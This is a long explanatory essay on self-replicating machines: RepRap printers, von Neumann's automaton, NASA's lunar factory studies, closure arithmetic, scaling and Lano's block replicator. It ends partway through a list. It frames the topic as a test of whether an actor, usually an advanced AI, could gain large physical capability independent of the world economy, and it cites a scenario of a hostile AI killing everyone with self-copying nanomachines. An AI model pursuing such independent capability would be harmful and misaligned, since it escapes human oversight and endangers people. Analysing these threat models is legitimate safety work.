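# Self-replicating machines and desktop fabrication: can ordinary-sized machines do what nanotechnology was expected to do?

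## What self-replicating machines and desktop printers are, and the claim they bear on

RepRap, short for "replicating rapid prototyper", is a family of desktop 3D printers that print some of the parts for further printers of the same kind. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, published the idea on the university's website in February 2004, and he and scattered volunteers then gave the designs away free. According to the RepRap website, the printer is "humanity's first general-purpose self-replicating manufacturing machine" and replicates by making a kit of itself, which somebody then has to assemble.

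Mathematicians began studying machines that copy themselves in the 1940s, and a 1980 NASA study planned factories that would multiply on the Moon. Desktop plastic printers are only loosely related to such machines, but people now cite them in a larger argument about whether anyone, usually an advanced AI, could build up great physical power without relying on the world's existing industry. The argument is also about whether this would require machines that build with single molecules.

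### How a printer turns a model into an object

Desktop fabrication means making objects from digital designs with small, cheap, computer-controlled machines. These include mills and laser cutters, but the most common is a printer that melts a plastic thread and lays it down in layers. RepRap's developers named this process fused-filament fabrication because the company Stratasys held the trademark on the older name. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), which Bowyer co-wrote, describes the steps in this process.

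Printing starts with a file that describes the object's surface as a mesh of triangles. A program on an ordinary computer cuts this model with a stack of horizontal planes. Each plane crosses some of the triangles, and each crossing gives a line segment. The program joins the segments into closed outlines, then fills each outline with a zigzag hatch for the nozzle to follow. The user chooses how dense the hatch is. A sparse honeycomb prints faster than a solid interior, but a solidly filled part can hold water or gas.

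Overhangs need extra care, since a printer cannot lay plastic on air. If L<sub>n</sub> is the area that layer n covers, the support needed at that level is

S<sub>n</sub> = L<sub>n+1</sub> − L<sub>n</sub>,

the part of the layer above with nothing beneath it. The program works from the top down and adds each layer's area to the next one below before it compares again, because a support needs something to stand on too. The end product is a list of simple motion commands called G-code.

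The first production RepRap, "Darwin", dates from 2007. Its frame is a cube of threaded steel rods, about half a metre on a side, held together by printed corner pieces and screws. Stepping motors, which turn in small fixed increments, drive the moving parts. Toothed belts move the print head horizontally at about 50 millimetres a second, and long screws move the build plate by one layer's thickness after each layer.

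In the second model, "Mendel", another stepping motor grips a plastic filament 3 mm thick and pushes it through an insulating sleeve into a heated brass chamber, where it melts and leaves through a nozzle 0.5 mm wide. The filament has 36 times the cross-section of the nozzle, so each millimetre that goes in comes out as a few centimetres of thread. The insulation protects the parts around the nozzle, many of which are made of the same sort of plastic as the filament.

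A sensor and a small computer coordinate all this. *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* (Bowyer, 2006) describes an early print head in which a cheap microcontroller reads a thermistor (a resistor that responds to temperature) on the nozzle, switches the heater on and off, and sets the speed and direction of the filament motor. Each motor that moves the head was to have its own microcontroller.

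The Mendel printer used ordinary technology. It ran off an old PC's power supply, positioned its head to within a tenth of a millimetre, and laid down 15 millilitres of plastic an hour, about a tablespoonful. The smallest features its makers had managed by 2010 were about 1.5 mm across. These were the teeth of gears for the machine itself.

### What counts as a copy

Whether such a machine "replicates" depends on the definition. Jones and colleagues rule out perfect replication, because thermodynamics and information theory do not allow information to be copied forever without loss. They instead use an engineer's definition, in which *self-replication* means making a copy of oneself, within stated tolerances, that works as well as the original. *Self-reproduction*, which all living things do, requires only an approximate copy, possibly with serious errors.

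Self-replication includes two narrower abilities. *Self-manufacture* is making some or all of one's own parts from raw materials, and *self-assembly* is putting a set of parts together into a copy of oneself. A machine that could turn raw materials into a working copy of itself without help would be *autotrophic*, the biologists' word for organisms that live on inorganic matter. Nobody had built one when the paper appeared. An *assisted self-replicator* has some but not all of the subsystems needed to do this, so people or other machines must supply the rest. RepRap is an assisted self-replicator that makes some of its own parts but does no assembly.

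The tolerance clause matters in practice because errors could otherwise accumulate over generations. Darwin's design includes adjusting screws, so a builder can set up a child machine to print as accurately as its parent. The machine does not make the callipers needed for this adjustment, just as it does not make its motors.

Other parts of the scheme are less precise. An etched circuit board might count as a raw material, or the blank copper-clad board, or only the copper, glass and resin. Jones and colleagues leave this to the judgment of a reasonable person, as a court would. The phrase "at least one but not all" also covers an enormous range. A printer that makes its own plastic brackets is an assisted replicator, and so is a factory that makes all its own parts except microchips. The label is therefore not very informative without a description of what the machine makes and what it has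 to import, which engineers discuss under the name "closure".

Bowyer's usage also shifted. In his founding essay, *Wealth Without Money* (2004), he wrote of a machine that would "self-copy, but not self-assemble". By "self-copy" he meant that the machine would make its own parts, though not all of them.

### Von Neumann's machine in a stockroom

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who also worked out the basic organisation of the modern computer, was the first person to treat self-replicating machines formally. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he described an imaginary machine surrounded by spare parts. Some accounts put it in a stockroom, but Burks, who edited and completed von Neumann's manuscript on the subject, describes it in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969) as floating on an endless lake with the parts drifting around it.

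The parts are simple: rigid girders, "muscles" that move things, elements that cut or fuse joints, and switches for the logic. The machine carries a tape of instructions. It picks up a part at random, checks whether it is the one the tape specifies, and if not, puts it back and picks another. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports how the test might work. The machine touches the part with a pair of contacts; a logic element will pass on a signal, a girder will not, and a muscle will contract. Once the machine has two of the right parts, it joins them, and it continues this way until it has built a second body. Then it copies its tape, puts the copy in the new body, and switches the new machine on.

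Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its instruction tape twice, first as orders to carry out and then as data to copy without interpreting it. This answers an old objection that such a machine is impossible because its instructions would have to include a description of themselves, which would have to include another, and so on without end. In his scheme, the tape is a zigzag of girders, where an extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for a one and a bare joint for a zero, so the machine can build the tape from the same parts as everything else.

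*From Idea to Reality*, a history of this period, points out that a machine that can follow any such tape can build other things besides itself. The theory therefore included general-purpose manufacturing as well as self-copying from the start.

Von Neumann set aside the question of fuel and energy for later, and he died in 1957 without completing a full design. Freitas and Merkle cite guesses that his machine would need hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts. The machine gets these parts ready-made from a stockroom, which can hide most of the difficulty of replication. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by plugging a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. To judge any claim of self-replication, we therefore need to know what the machine was given ready-made.

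### Two lunar factories

Freitas and Gilbreath edited the report of a ten-week NASA summer study held in California in 1980. Self-replication appealed to the space agency because it could greatly shorten large projects. A workshop the year before had considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from a first shipment of 100 tons of machinery. Freitas and Merkle recount the workshop's estimate that this would take 6,000 years with ordinary machines but less than 20 with machines that first made more machines.

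The study's Replicating Systems Concepts Team worked out two designs, both described in the report's *Feasibility* section. In the first, *unit replication*, a complete factory digs up lunar soil, refines it into bars and sheets, and turns those into parts, which a "universal constructor" assembles into a second complete factory. In one plan, each factory builds three others and then switches permanently to making useful goods, which gives 40 factories after three generations. In the second design, *unit growth*, a circular seed factory of 100 tons spreads outward until it reaches a set adult size, with its chemical, fabrication and assembly sectors all expanding at the same rate.

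Freitas and Merkle compare the first to an organism and the second to a population of specialists. In the second, no single machine needs to copy itself. For example, a lathe cannot make another lathe, but a well-stocked machine shop run by people or robots can make every tool it contains.

Jones and colleagues later described the contrast more simply, as one between a workshop that makes all its own equipment and a single device that makes all its own parts, and they pointed out that the device might be small enough for every home. This is their own interpretation. Both of NASA's designs were entire industrial plants, and the reference design for unit replication assumed a solar power station of tens of gigawatts, while Mendel drew 60 watts.

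Bowyer saw that the workshop is hard to shrink because it must be able to make its own tools. Each new tool makes any given item easier to produce, but it is also another item the workshop must be able to make. He wanted a single versatile machine instead.

### Why Bowyer left assembly to people

NASA's team planned to start with assembly. In its first demonstration, a robot arm would have built another arm from supplied parts. The system would not have had to make its own parts from metal stock until the third of four phases. Bowyer instead began with a machine that would make parts for people to assemble.

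Jones and colleagues record that the reasoning came from biology. Hardly any organism is self-sufficient, and plants and animals reproduce with the help of other species. Researchers had tended to want a replicator that needed no help, but one on Earth might do better to rely on others as organisms do. Samuel Butler had made the point in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, writing that nobody says red clover has no reproductive system just because it needs the humble bee (bumblebee) to reproduce.

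So Bowyer looked for a similar exchange between machines and people. A machine can make the same accurate shape repeatedly but is poor at handling tasks that a small child finds easy, so the printer would make parts for new printers and its owner would assemble them. The owner would help the printer reproduce, as a bee does clover, and in place of nectar would get the other things the printer could make. Bowyer's first suggestions included combs, coat hooks and cat flaps.

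Printing needs very little force, so RepRap could do without the heavy cast base of a milling machine, and its software doesn't have to keep a cutting tool from colliding with anything. Bowyer rejected printing methods that use lasers or inkjet heads because a printer probably couldn't make either, at least at first. His 2004 list of parts to buy included only screws, brass bushes, grease, chips and sensors, a power supply, and stepping motors. RepRap builders use the word "vitamins" for parts that the machine needs but cannot make.

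The licence is free for the same reason. A company that sold a self-copying machine for €1,000 would sell only one, because the buyer could sell copies for €900 and the next owner could sell them for €800.

Bowyer also hoped for exponential growth. Suppose a moulding machine makes 10,000 combs an hour, and a RepRap makes one comb and one copy of itself a day. After 18 days of doubling, the RepRaps make more combs per day than the moulding machine. The arithmetic is right, but each RepRap would need a daily supply of motors and chips and an owner willing to spend the day assembling the copy. A replicator that depends on people can multiply only as fast as people want it to. That was not a defect for Bowyer's purposes. Jones and colleagues grant that self-sufficiency matters for a machine on another planet, but ask why anyone should want it on Earth.

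### Molecular nanotechnology, and the claim

People who worry about an actor with no wish to bargain focus much of their discussion on molecular nanotechnology, which is proposed manufacturing by molecular-scale machines that put atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a 1959 speech in which the physicist Richard Feynman said that the laws of physics, as far as he could see, do not forbid "maneuvering things atom by atom". Eric Drexler later gave the idea its best-known form, the assembler. The book reproduces his comparison of the assembler with a factory robot. It would be a computer-controlled arm that follows a series of instructions to move molecular tools, but thousands of such arms would fit in a cube a thousandth of a millimetre on a side. A factory of these arms could make the components of another factory, and so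 multiply.

In debates about advanced AI, people often cite this technology as the means by which an AI could act on the physical world. The essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which a hostile AI invents molecular nanotechnology and kills everyone with tiny self-copying machines. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that self-copying factories of ordinary robots would have much the same practical consequences as molecular nanotechnology. RepRap also comes up in these discussions. GOOD's *Building the Everything Machine* presents it as a self-replicating manufacturing unit that already exists, with atom-by-atom fabrication as the ultimate version.

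The claim to be tested is this: whoever wants large, fast physical capability that does not depend on the existing economy needs molecular nanotechnology.

To refute the claim, a macroscopic replicator, meaning a self-copying machine or factory built of ordinary-sized parts, would have to grow large, grow fast, and do both without supplies from the economy around it. The world's industry is large and, as a whole, makes its own equipment, which is why Bowyer could call human engineering a universal constructor, but using it would not make anyone independent of that economy. A RepRap prints its brackets unattended, but then sits idle until a person supplies the motors.

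## Theory: what a machine needs in order to copy itself

*Closure* is the degree to which a system can make everything it needs to copy itself. A RepRap is far from full closure because it cannot make its own motors or chips. *Feasibility*, the chapter of NASA's 1980 study that deals with closure, assesses it by comparing what a factory can produce with what it consists of. If the factory can produce every component and input, it may be able to copy itself; otherwise, something has to come from outside. A factory with full closure still takes in soil and sunlight, but nobody has to send it anything.

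NASA's team, and later Freitas and Merkle, listed three requirements: closure of matter, energy and information. Matter includes chemical elements and finished parts, and a factory can have all it needs of one but not the other. Precision also matters, because replication stops when a copy is too inaccurate to make another.

### Parts, and the machines that make them

Checking for parts closure means listing every part of the factory and asking whether the factory could have made it. One missing part can lead to half a dozen more. Suppose the only part a self-copying printer can't make is its motor. The motor needs insulated wire and a core of thin steel layers. A machine that pulls metal through a die can make the wire, but this machine has gears, rollers and a very hard die, none of which the printer can make. A furnace and a grinder could produce the die, but the furnace needs a heat-resistant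 lining and the grinder needs an abrasive wheel.

NASA's team stated the condition for this to stop. If making each part requires, on average, more than one new part, the list grows forever. If it requires fewer than one, the list is finite. Starting with P parts, each of which brings in r new ones, the total is

P(1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = P / (1 − r), for r less than 1.

If the initial design has 1,000 parts, the finished design has 2,000 parts when r = 0.5, 10,000 when r = 0.9, and 100,000 when r = 0.99. So even if the regress ends, the resulting factory can be too large for anyone to build.

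Reuse lowers r. The wire-drawing machine needs a motor, but the motor is already on the list. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, calls the motor the linchpin of self-replication for roughly this reason. He points out that lathes, milling machines and drill presses are all arrangements of motors, and that pumps, crushers and excavators also depend on them. He would also limit the variety of materials, parts and processes from the start, because every unique part requires its own processes.

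There is a general argument that the regress must end. In *Self-replicating systems* (1980), the NASA engineers Georg von Tiesenhausen and W. A. Darbro imagined taking apart every machine in existence, which would leave a finite number of kinds of part. Some machines make more than one kind, so there are fewer operations than parts, and a finite set of machines can carry them all out. Freitas and Merkle quote a shorter version by the engineer George Friedman, who argued that the factories of the United States must be able, as a system, to produce more factories, since the existing ones must have come from somewhere.

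I would not treat either version as evidence of much more than possibility. A finite set can be as big as a national economy, and NASA's team conceded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown. Freitas and Merkle also mention Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber and made cars with almost no parts from outside suppliers. But making every part of a car is a much easier test than making every part of the plant, which included blast furnaces.

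Designers would have to close the gaps one by one. In NASA's procedure, the designer compares each thing the factory needs with what it can make, adds a machine for each gap, and then checks the new machine's needs in the same way. In each round, the designer has to check whether the factory can make every kind of part, enough of each, and fast enough. A single lathe, for example, might be able to make every shaft in the factory but take ten years to do it. Once the gaps have closed, the designer repeats the process to remove surplus capacity.

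Freitas and Merkle liken this to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters. Changing "nine" to "ten" fixes one count but makes the totals for i, n and t wrong. NASA's team thought its own procedure was workable but cumbersome.

### Materials, energy and information

A factory may have every machine it needs and still run short of an element. NASA's team measured this with an *extraction ratio*, the mass of soil the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of product:

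R<sub>n</sub> = O<sub>n</sub> / (E<sub>n</sub> I<sub>n</sub>).

Here O<sub>n</sub> is the element's share of the product, I<sub>n</sub> its share of the soil, and E<sub>n</sub> the fraction that the process recovers. For example, a machine might be half iron and 0.1% copper, with the rest made of common elements. The lunar soil in NASA's table is 13.2% iron and 14.4 parts per million copper, and the team assumed 93% recovery. Each kilogram of machine would then need about 4 kg of soil for its iron and about 75 kg for its gram of copper.

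If the factory extracts every element in sequence from the same soil, the scarcest element determines how much soil it needs. The team tried three recipes. One that imitated American industry, with 84 elements, needed 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product for full closure. A simpler mix of 28 elements needed 1,631 kg, and the lunar factory's own list of 18 elements needed only 45 kg. All three passed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product, so full closure took from several times to more than a thousand times as much soil as 90% closure. The true figures for full closure are probably higher, because the team assumed the same 93% recovery for elements present in parts per billion as for iron.

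Designers can avoid some of this by substituting materials. A flow chart in *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the study's chapter on the design, shows aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt. Aluminium makes up almost 7% of the lunar soil. The team also concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth.

Processing soil also accounts for much of the factory's mass and power. In the estimates for the 100-ton seed, the chemical processing equipment weighs 15 to 76 tons, while the assembly robots weigh at most 1.2 tons. Chemical processing also uses most of the power, which the team could only place between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. For energy closure, the factory has to make a power plant for its copy as well as run its own. In this design, the power plant is a roof of solar cells weighing 22 tons, more than a fifth of the seed.

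Information closure means that the system can direct all this work itself. NASA's team estimated that a description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card, so storage is no longer an obstacle. Freitas and Merkle treat computer viruses, which copy themselves without help, as proof that full information closure is possible. I find this unconvincing for factories, because a virus only has to copy a file on a working computer, while a factory's controller has to detect faults such as a seized bearing and respond to them.

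NASA's team allowed for people to supply this control remotely from Earth, or even to live in the factory. Freitas and Merkle would still call such a system self-replicating, provided it makes all its own structure. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a factory that needs a thousand operators depends on the people who supply them.

### Precision across generations

Copying can lose accuracy a little at a time. If each machine reproduces its parent's dimensions to within 0.1 mm and nobody checks, the errors after 20 generations could add up to 2 mm if they all went the same way, or about 0.45 mm if they were random. If the builder instead adjusts every new machine to match a gauge accurate to 0.01 mm, the twentieth machine is as good as the first, because its error depends on the gauge and the adjustment, not on earlier machines. Darwin's adjusting screws, set with callipers, worked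 this way.

A machine can make another machine more accurate than itself. Freitas and Merkle quote the roboticist Charles Rosen, who pointed out that early lathes made parts for better lathes, which made parts for even better ones. This works because a builder can keep measuring a rough part and removing material until it fits. NASA's lunar factory would have cast most parts roughly and used lasers to finish those that needed close tolerances.

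Foresight Institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations* suggests a similar combination for a small replicator ("KSRM" stands for kinematic self-replicating machine). Its builders would start with a machine that deposits material, a mill that improves the surfaces, and a pair of remote-controlled hands, then see how close to closure they could get. Ellery's first motor shows why the mill might matter. The coarse layers of its printed plastic parts rubbed so badly that he made the next version from aluminium and steel.

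Automated factories do much of their measuring while they work. At a plant that the Japanese robot maker Fanuc reopened in 1998, a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots. Freitas and Merkle report that it uses a three-dimensional vision sensor and six force sensors to correct random errors in the parts' positions, so the parts don't have to arrive in exactly the right place.

NASA's team also proposed a "Fertility Test", which a robot would pass only if it built a copy of itself from supplied parts and that copy then built another. The test would catch a copy that looks right but cannot work. It would probably miss a slow drift, since an error of 0.1 mm per generation is hard to see after two generations.

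### What the last few per cent cost

Most proposals stop short of full closure. NASA's team cited earlier studies of manufacturing in space that put closure at 90–96%, with the remaining 4–10% supplied as "vitamins". Those studies dealt with factories that made other products, so the figures are not estimates for a machine that copies itself. Still, Friedman noted that at 96% closure, a lunar project would have to ship only one twenty-fifth of the mass.

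The trouble comes with growth. Let a machine have mass M and make a fraction c of itself, by mass. Each copy then imports (1 − c)M, and N copies import

(1 − c)MN.

Imports grow as fast as the population. A 100 kg machine with c = 0.96 needs 4 kg of imports per copy. After 20 doublings there are 1,048,576 machines, and building them has taken about 4,200 tonnes of imports, half of it for the last doubling.

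Raising c to 99% cuts the requirement for the same million machines to about 1,050 tonnes, but two more doublings of the population bring it back to 4,200 tonnes. If the annual supply is fixed, exponential growth stops. A supplier who delivers 4 tonnes a year can support 1,000 new machines a year, whether the existing population is a thousand or a million.

Closure by mass can also make a machine look more independent than it is. In the copper example above, a factory that processed only enough soil for the iron would reach more than 99.9% closure by mass but lack nearly all of its copper. Similarly, if the 4 kg of imports in the 100 kg machine account for half its cost, the machine is 96% self-made by mass but 50% by value. RepRap's self-made share also depends on the measure.

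Microchips top everyone's list of vitamins because, as Friedman observed, it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of them. Ellery estimates that a chip foundry costs around 10 billion dollars and counts some 30 physical and chemical processes inside it. He rules it out as part of a self-replicating system. A machine might therefore be able to make all of itself except ten grams of chips and still depend on some of the most elaborate factories in existence.

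Chips are easy to store because they weigh so little. At ten grams per machine, ten tonnes would be enough for a million machines. A stockpile could cover many doublings before anyone had to build a foundry, though it wouldn't give closure. Stockpiling works less well for motors or bearings, which weigh far more.

### An industry that starts below closure

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), working at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, started from this arithmetic in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. They wanted to build a lunar industry without paying to launch a 100-ton seed factory. Their plan begins with equipment that cannot copy itself and improves it over six main generations until it can make everything it needs.

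The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It includes excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth would operate remotely. This equipment makes a second generation that is worse than the first. It consists of crude alloys and weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare the early lunar machines to those of the 1700s, with later generations gradually improving to modern standards.

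Earth first sends complete machines, then boxes of electronics, and later only chips. The target share of electronics made on the Moon is 90% in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. The fourth generation builds the chip-making machines, using chips from Earth. These machines could all stand in one laboratory and supply the rest of the Moon, which is one reason Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" and talk about an industry.

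They put the time needed at about 20 years and give two main cases, both with a new generation every two years:

| | Slower manufacturing | Fastest manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Landed from Earth | 12 tonnes | 41 tonnes |
| Industry at the end | 156 tonnes | up to 40,000 tonnes |
| Humanoid robots at the end | 60 | up to 100,000 |

The slower case requires launching little mass from Earth because the industry stays near 100 tonnes until it reaches full closure, and only then grows exponentially. In the formula, N stays small as long as c is below 1. When Metzger and colleagues ran the model with no chips ever made on the Moon, the mass launched from Earth rose exponentially, as expected.

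The model is a spreadsheet, and its results depend heavily on the inputs. Cutting the time in sunlight from 70% to 40% reduces growth by more than a factor of ten. If the robots work three times more slowly, the landed mass rises to about 83 tonnes, unless the schedule is extended by six to eight years. More importantly, the percentages for electronics are targets the modellers chose. The spreadsheet does not test whether machines built from crude alloys could lead to chip-making machines two generations later. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment "very rough" and leave out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators.

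I think the order of events is the most useful part of the proposal. The industry relies on Earth while it is small and cheap to supply, then becomes independent before it grows large. Someone on Earth could in principle do the same, buying from ordinary suppliers at first instead of receiving shipments by rocket.

### Why smaller machines copy faster

A machine cannot copy itself faster than it can process its own mass. One of Metzger's larger printers weighs 300 kg. If it lays down 0.1 kg an hour for 70% of the time, it needs about 4,300 hours, or six months, to print its own weight. (Metzger and colleagues give three months, which fits their smaller printer of 169 kg.)

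Adding more printers speeds up the copying of everything else, but each one also adds 300 kg to the mass that must be copied. J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* treats the same problem in general terms. If a replicator takes s operations to build, and has n working units that each perform a operations per second, a copy takes s/(na) seconds. Doubling n doesn't shorten that time if it also doubles s.

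What helps is more output per kilogram of machine. Metzger and colleagues would get it by printing moulds and casting the parts, which they expected to raise the rate to 1 kg an hour. Another way is to make the machine smaller. Suppose we shrink every dimension in proportion to a length L and keep the speed of the moving parts the same:

- An arm has less distance to cover, so the time for one cycle falls in proportion to L.
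- The part that it handles in each cycle has a mass proportional to L³, so output per second is proportional to L³/L = L².
- The machine's own mass is proportional to L³, so output per unit of machine mass is proportional to L²/L³ = 1/L.

A machine one-tenth as long therefore produces a hundredth as much, but a thousand of them weigh the same as the original and together produce ten times as much. Copying time falls in proportion to length, or to the cube root of mass.

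The main theoretical argument for molecular machines is that they could copy themselves quickly. Freitas and Merkle consider a molecular arm designed by Drexler, with about 4 million atoms in some 50 parts. If it placed a million atoms a second, it could handle its own mass in four seconds. The arm exists only as a design, and the four seconds don't include making the molecular feedstock or the control system. But even if a whole nanotechnological replicator took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, as Freitas and Merkle suggest, 20 doublings would take less than six hours.

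They also compared copying time with mass for 126 biological species and nine artificial replicators, some built and some only proposed. The trend line was

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ M<sup>1/4</sup>,

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. Living things follow a fourth root instead of a cube root, probably because of the branching networks that distribute material inside them. Freitas and Merkle say that the proposals for large replicators lie close to this line, and conclude that such machines would take months or years to copy themselves.

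The chart's points for artificial replicators are weak evidence of how fast a real factory would be, because they are design assumptions. The NASA team, for example, picked one year as a round working figure for its 100-ton factory, while the formula gives about ten years for that mass. The points do suggest that people who have thought about large replicators tend to expect months or years.

The scaling argument also fails in several ways. Some processes have a minimum size. NASA's team reported that the smallest practical plant for its acid-based extraction would weigh about 1,000 kg, and its design already used two plants of 1,250 kg each. A factory under 100 tons would need a different design. A chip foundry is even harder to shrink, because the chips are already tiny and the equipment is large for other reasons.

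How fast a machine can copy itself also depends on the parts it is given. A robot that clicks together a few ready-made modules can copy itself much faster than its mass would suggest, because someone else has already done most of the manufacturing. Freitas proposed in 1996 that a replicator works best with parts about as large as its own. A robot built from centimetre-sized parts would waste time if it had to assemble them from microscopic pieces or cut them from large blocks. A small machine therefore gains the full advantage of its size only if its feedstock is also small.

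Heat sets another limit. If a kilogram of product takes the same energy at every scale, then power per kilogram of machine also rises as 1/L. A single tiny machine can stay cool because it has a lot of surface for its mass, but a cubic metre packed with them has only its outer surface through which to lose heat.

Freitas and Merkle conclude that only microscopic replicators make commercial sense, because investors won't wait 2 to 20 years for a factory to multiply a millionfold. They may well be right about investors, but that doesn't mean larger machines cannot multiply or that nobody else would have a reason to wait.

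### A replicator made of blocks

Von Neumann left the mechanical details of his machine unfinished. In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) worked out many of them for a world made of cubes, using five types of block. Simple blocks are inert building material. Movers expand and push other blocks, Gluers join blocks that pass over them, and Sorters have ridges that detect markings on other blocks. Dissolvable blocks hold a structure in place during construction and then disappear.

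Lano built six kinds of small machine from these blocks, modelled on the machinery of a living cell. The instructions are a tape of blocks with a pattern of bumps. A Stick-Maker glues Simple blocks into short rods, and a Copier presses the rods against the tape to make a second tape. Meanwhile, the Sorter separates loose blocks by type, and the Recyclers load each type onto a carrier whose shape identifies that type. The Decoder tries carriers against the tape. When one fits, the tape moves on and the carrier releases its block. This produces a stream of blocks in the right order, which the Builder glues into rows, then sheets, then a solid object. The Builder can make another Builder this way.

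A minimum set has 19 machines: seven Sorters, eight Recyclers and one each of the other four types. Each machine contains about 120 blocks, so the set contains about 2,280. Lano puts the tape at 72,960 blocks. His figure of eight blocks per instruction would give only 18,240 for that many machine blocks, but by either count the tape has far more blocks than the machines.

The design has a small version of the regress of missing parts, because every additional type of block needs its own Recycler and a larger Sorter, and these extra machines make the tape longer. Counting only five types also understates the variety, since a Mover that pushes left is a different part from one that pushes up. Lano thinks fewer than eight varieties would be impossible, and fewer than 16 would take "some imaginative tricks".

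In this design, the tape and the shapes of the blocks direct the assembly, so it doesn't need the outside computer that some earlier designs used. It is good evidence that simple mechanical parts can sort, read, copy and build.

Lano's simulation is much weaker evidence that anyone could build such a system. It has no gravity, viscosity or rotation, and glued blocks never break. Blocks arrive in unlimited supply and the Movers come ready to move, so the system is given the parts that are hardest to manufacture. Only about 4% of randomly oriented blocks would pass the Sorter the right way round. Lano also expects jams to be a serious problem, since one stuck machine could stop the rest.

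Lano also did not show how to arrange the machines, carry blocks between them, or start and stop them at the right times. He says this control system appears to be much more complex than von Neumann indicated. He nevertheless describes self-replication as within reach of current technology. His simulations cannot support that claim, because he tested the machines one at a time and never ran a complete copying cycle.

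## Measurements: how much of itself a RepRap printer makes

### The first copy

The first RepRap to come from another RepRap started working at the University of Bath on 29 May 2008. Its parent was a Darwin whose own plastic parts were printed on a commercial Stratasys machine, because no RepRap existed yet. Ed Sells, who designed Darwin's mechanical parts for his doctorate under Bowyer, reports in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (2009) that the parent took about 100 hours to print the child's parts, and that Vik Olliver, a volunteer developer from New Zealand, took about 20 hours to assemble them.

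The parent printed the brackets, belt clamps, bearing inserts and print-head housing in polylactic acid (PLA), a plant-based plastic. The team bought everything else: motors, circuit boards, steel rods, belts, toothed pulleys, a fibreboard bed, a brass nozzle, and several hundred nuts, bolts and washers. Sells puts the cost at about £300, apparently for the mechanical materials only. Jones and colleagues later put the retail cost of Darwin's materials at €500.

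RepRap Ltd's *RepRap's birthday* (2016) recounts that the child did not work when Olliver, Sells and Bowyer first switched it on, because they had cut one of the drive belts too long. They found that it printed perfectly if someone held a screwdriver against the belt, so they designed a belt tensioner, had the child print it while the screwdriver stayed in place, and fitted it to the machine. Jones and colleagues report that the tensioner took about 20 minutes and was ready at 14:00 UTC. Make:'s *RepRap achieves replication* (2008) gave a smoother account, announcing that the child had produced its first good part a few minutes after assembly.

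This one small tensioner is weak evidence that quality does not degenerate from parent to child, though Sells took it as proof. NASA's proposed Fertility Test would have required the child to produce a whole working grandchild, and in 2008 the RepRap child had only repaired itself.

### Thirteen per cent or 48 per cent

Sells could have measured Darwin's self-made share by mass, by volume or by number of parts. He chose the number of parts, on the grounds that each part is a separate element of the design. On this measure, Darwin made 13% of itself. Fasteners were 73% of all the parts, and the printer made none of them. Leaving them out raises the share to 48%, the figure that people usually quote. The two numbers describe the same machine:

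0.48 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.48 × 0.27 ≈ 0.13.

Sells left out the fasteners because they add many bought parts, and glue could replace them in most joints of a finished product. Each joint needs at least two fasteners, and each fastener usually consists of a bolt, a nut and two washers, so one printed bracket can require eight bought pieces. Darwin used them because it was a research machine that its builders wanted to be able to take apart. Jones and colleagues note that glue would make the printer harder to repair. The 13% figure therefore describes the actual machine in Bath, while the 48% applies to a glued version that nobody had built. Later designs also kept their bolts. RepRap's *Prusa Mendel iteration 2 Documentation* (2011) lists 74 nuts and 73 washers in the 8 mm size alone for a simplified Mendel.

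Another of Sells's counting rules raises the measured share of its own parts that the printer makes. He counts a complete circuit board or a motor as one part, so a board covered in chips counts the same as a cable tie.

Data published by Jones and colleagues also allow a rough estimate by mass. Darwin has 1,200 ml of printed parts. These are not quite solid, and 15 ml of plastic makes about 19 ml of part, so they contain about 950 ml of plastic. At PLA's density of about 1.24 grams per millilitre, this weighs 1.2 kg, or roughly 8% of the 14 kg machine. The same calculation for Mendel gives 1.1 kg out of 7 kg, or 16%. The self-made share by mass doubled between the two models because Mendel's designers had removed a lot of bought metal, while the share by count, excluding fasteners, stayed at 48%.

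The share stayed there partly because Mendel's designers added ball bearings to make the printer more robust. When some builders replaced these with plain bearings, which are sleeves that slide on a rod, the share rose to 57%. Designers face this choice repeatedly, because they can usually print one more part if they accept a worse version of it.

### Sells's projections of 67% and 94%

Sells also checked each of Darwin's bought parts and found that the machine could have printed many of them, including the springs, the bed and the gearbox bearings, which he had bought for convenience. The printer was not quite accurate enough to make toothed pulleys, but a commercial machine of the same type already could. Sells estimated that about a year's work, with no new printing process, could raise the printed share, excluding fasteners, to 67%.

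About half of this increase comes from cable ties. Darwin has 25 of them, Sells counts each one as a part, and his projection replaces them all with printed clips. The new pulleys, springs and bed sections together add fewer parts than the clips do. Printing clips is sensible, but it brings the printer hardly any closer to independence.

The higher projection, 94%, required three new print heads, which Sells expected to take about two years:

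- A resin head would lay down a liquid that sets hard under ultraviolet light. It would make the rods, screws and bearing surfaces, along with the hot parts of the print head.
- A head for flexible polymer would make the drive belts.
- A head for metal alloy would make the conducting tracks of circuit boards.

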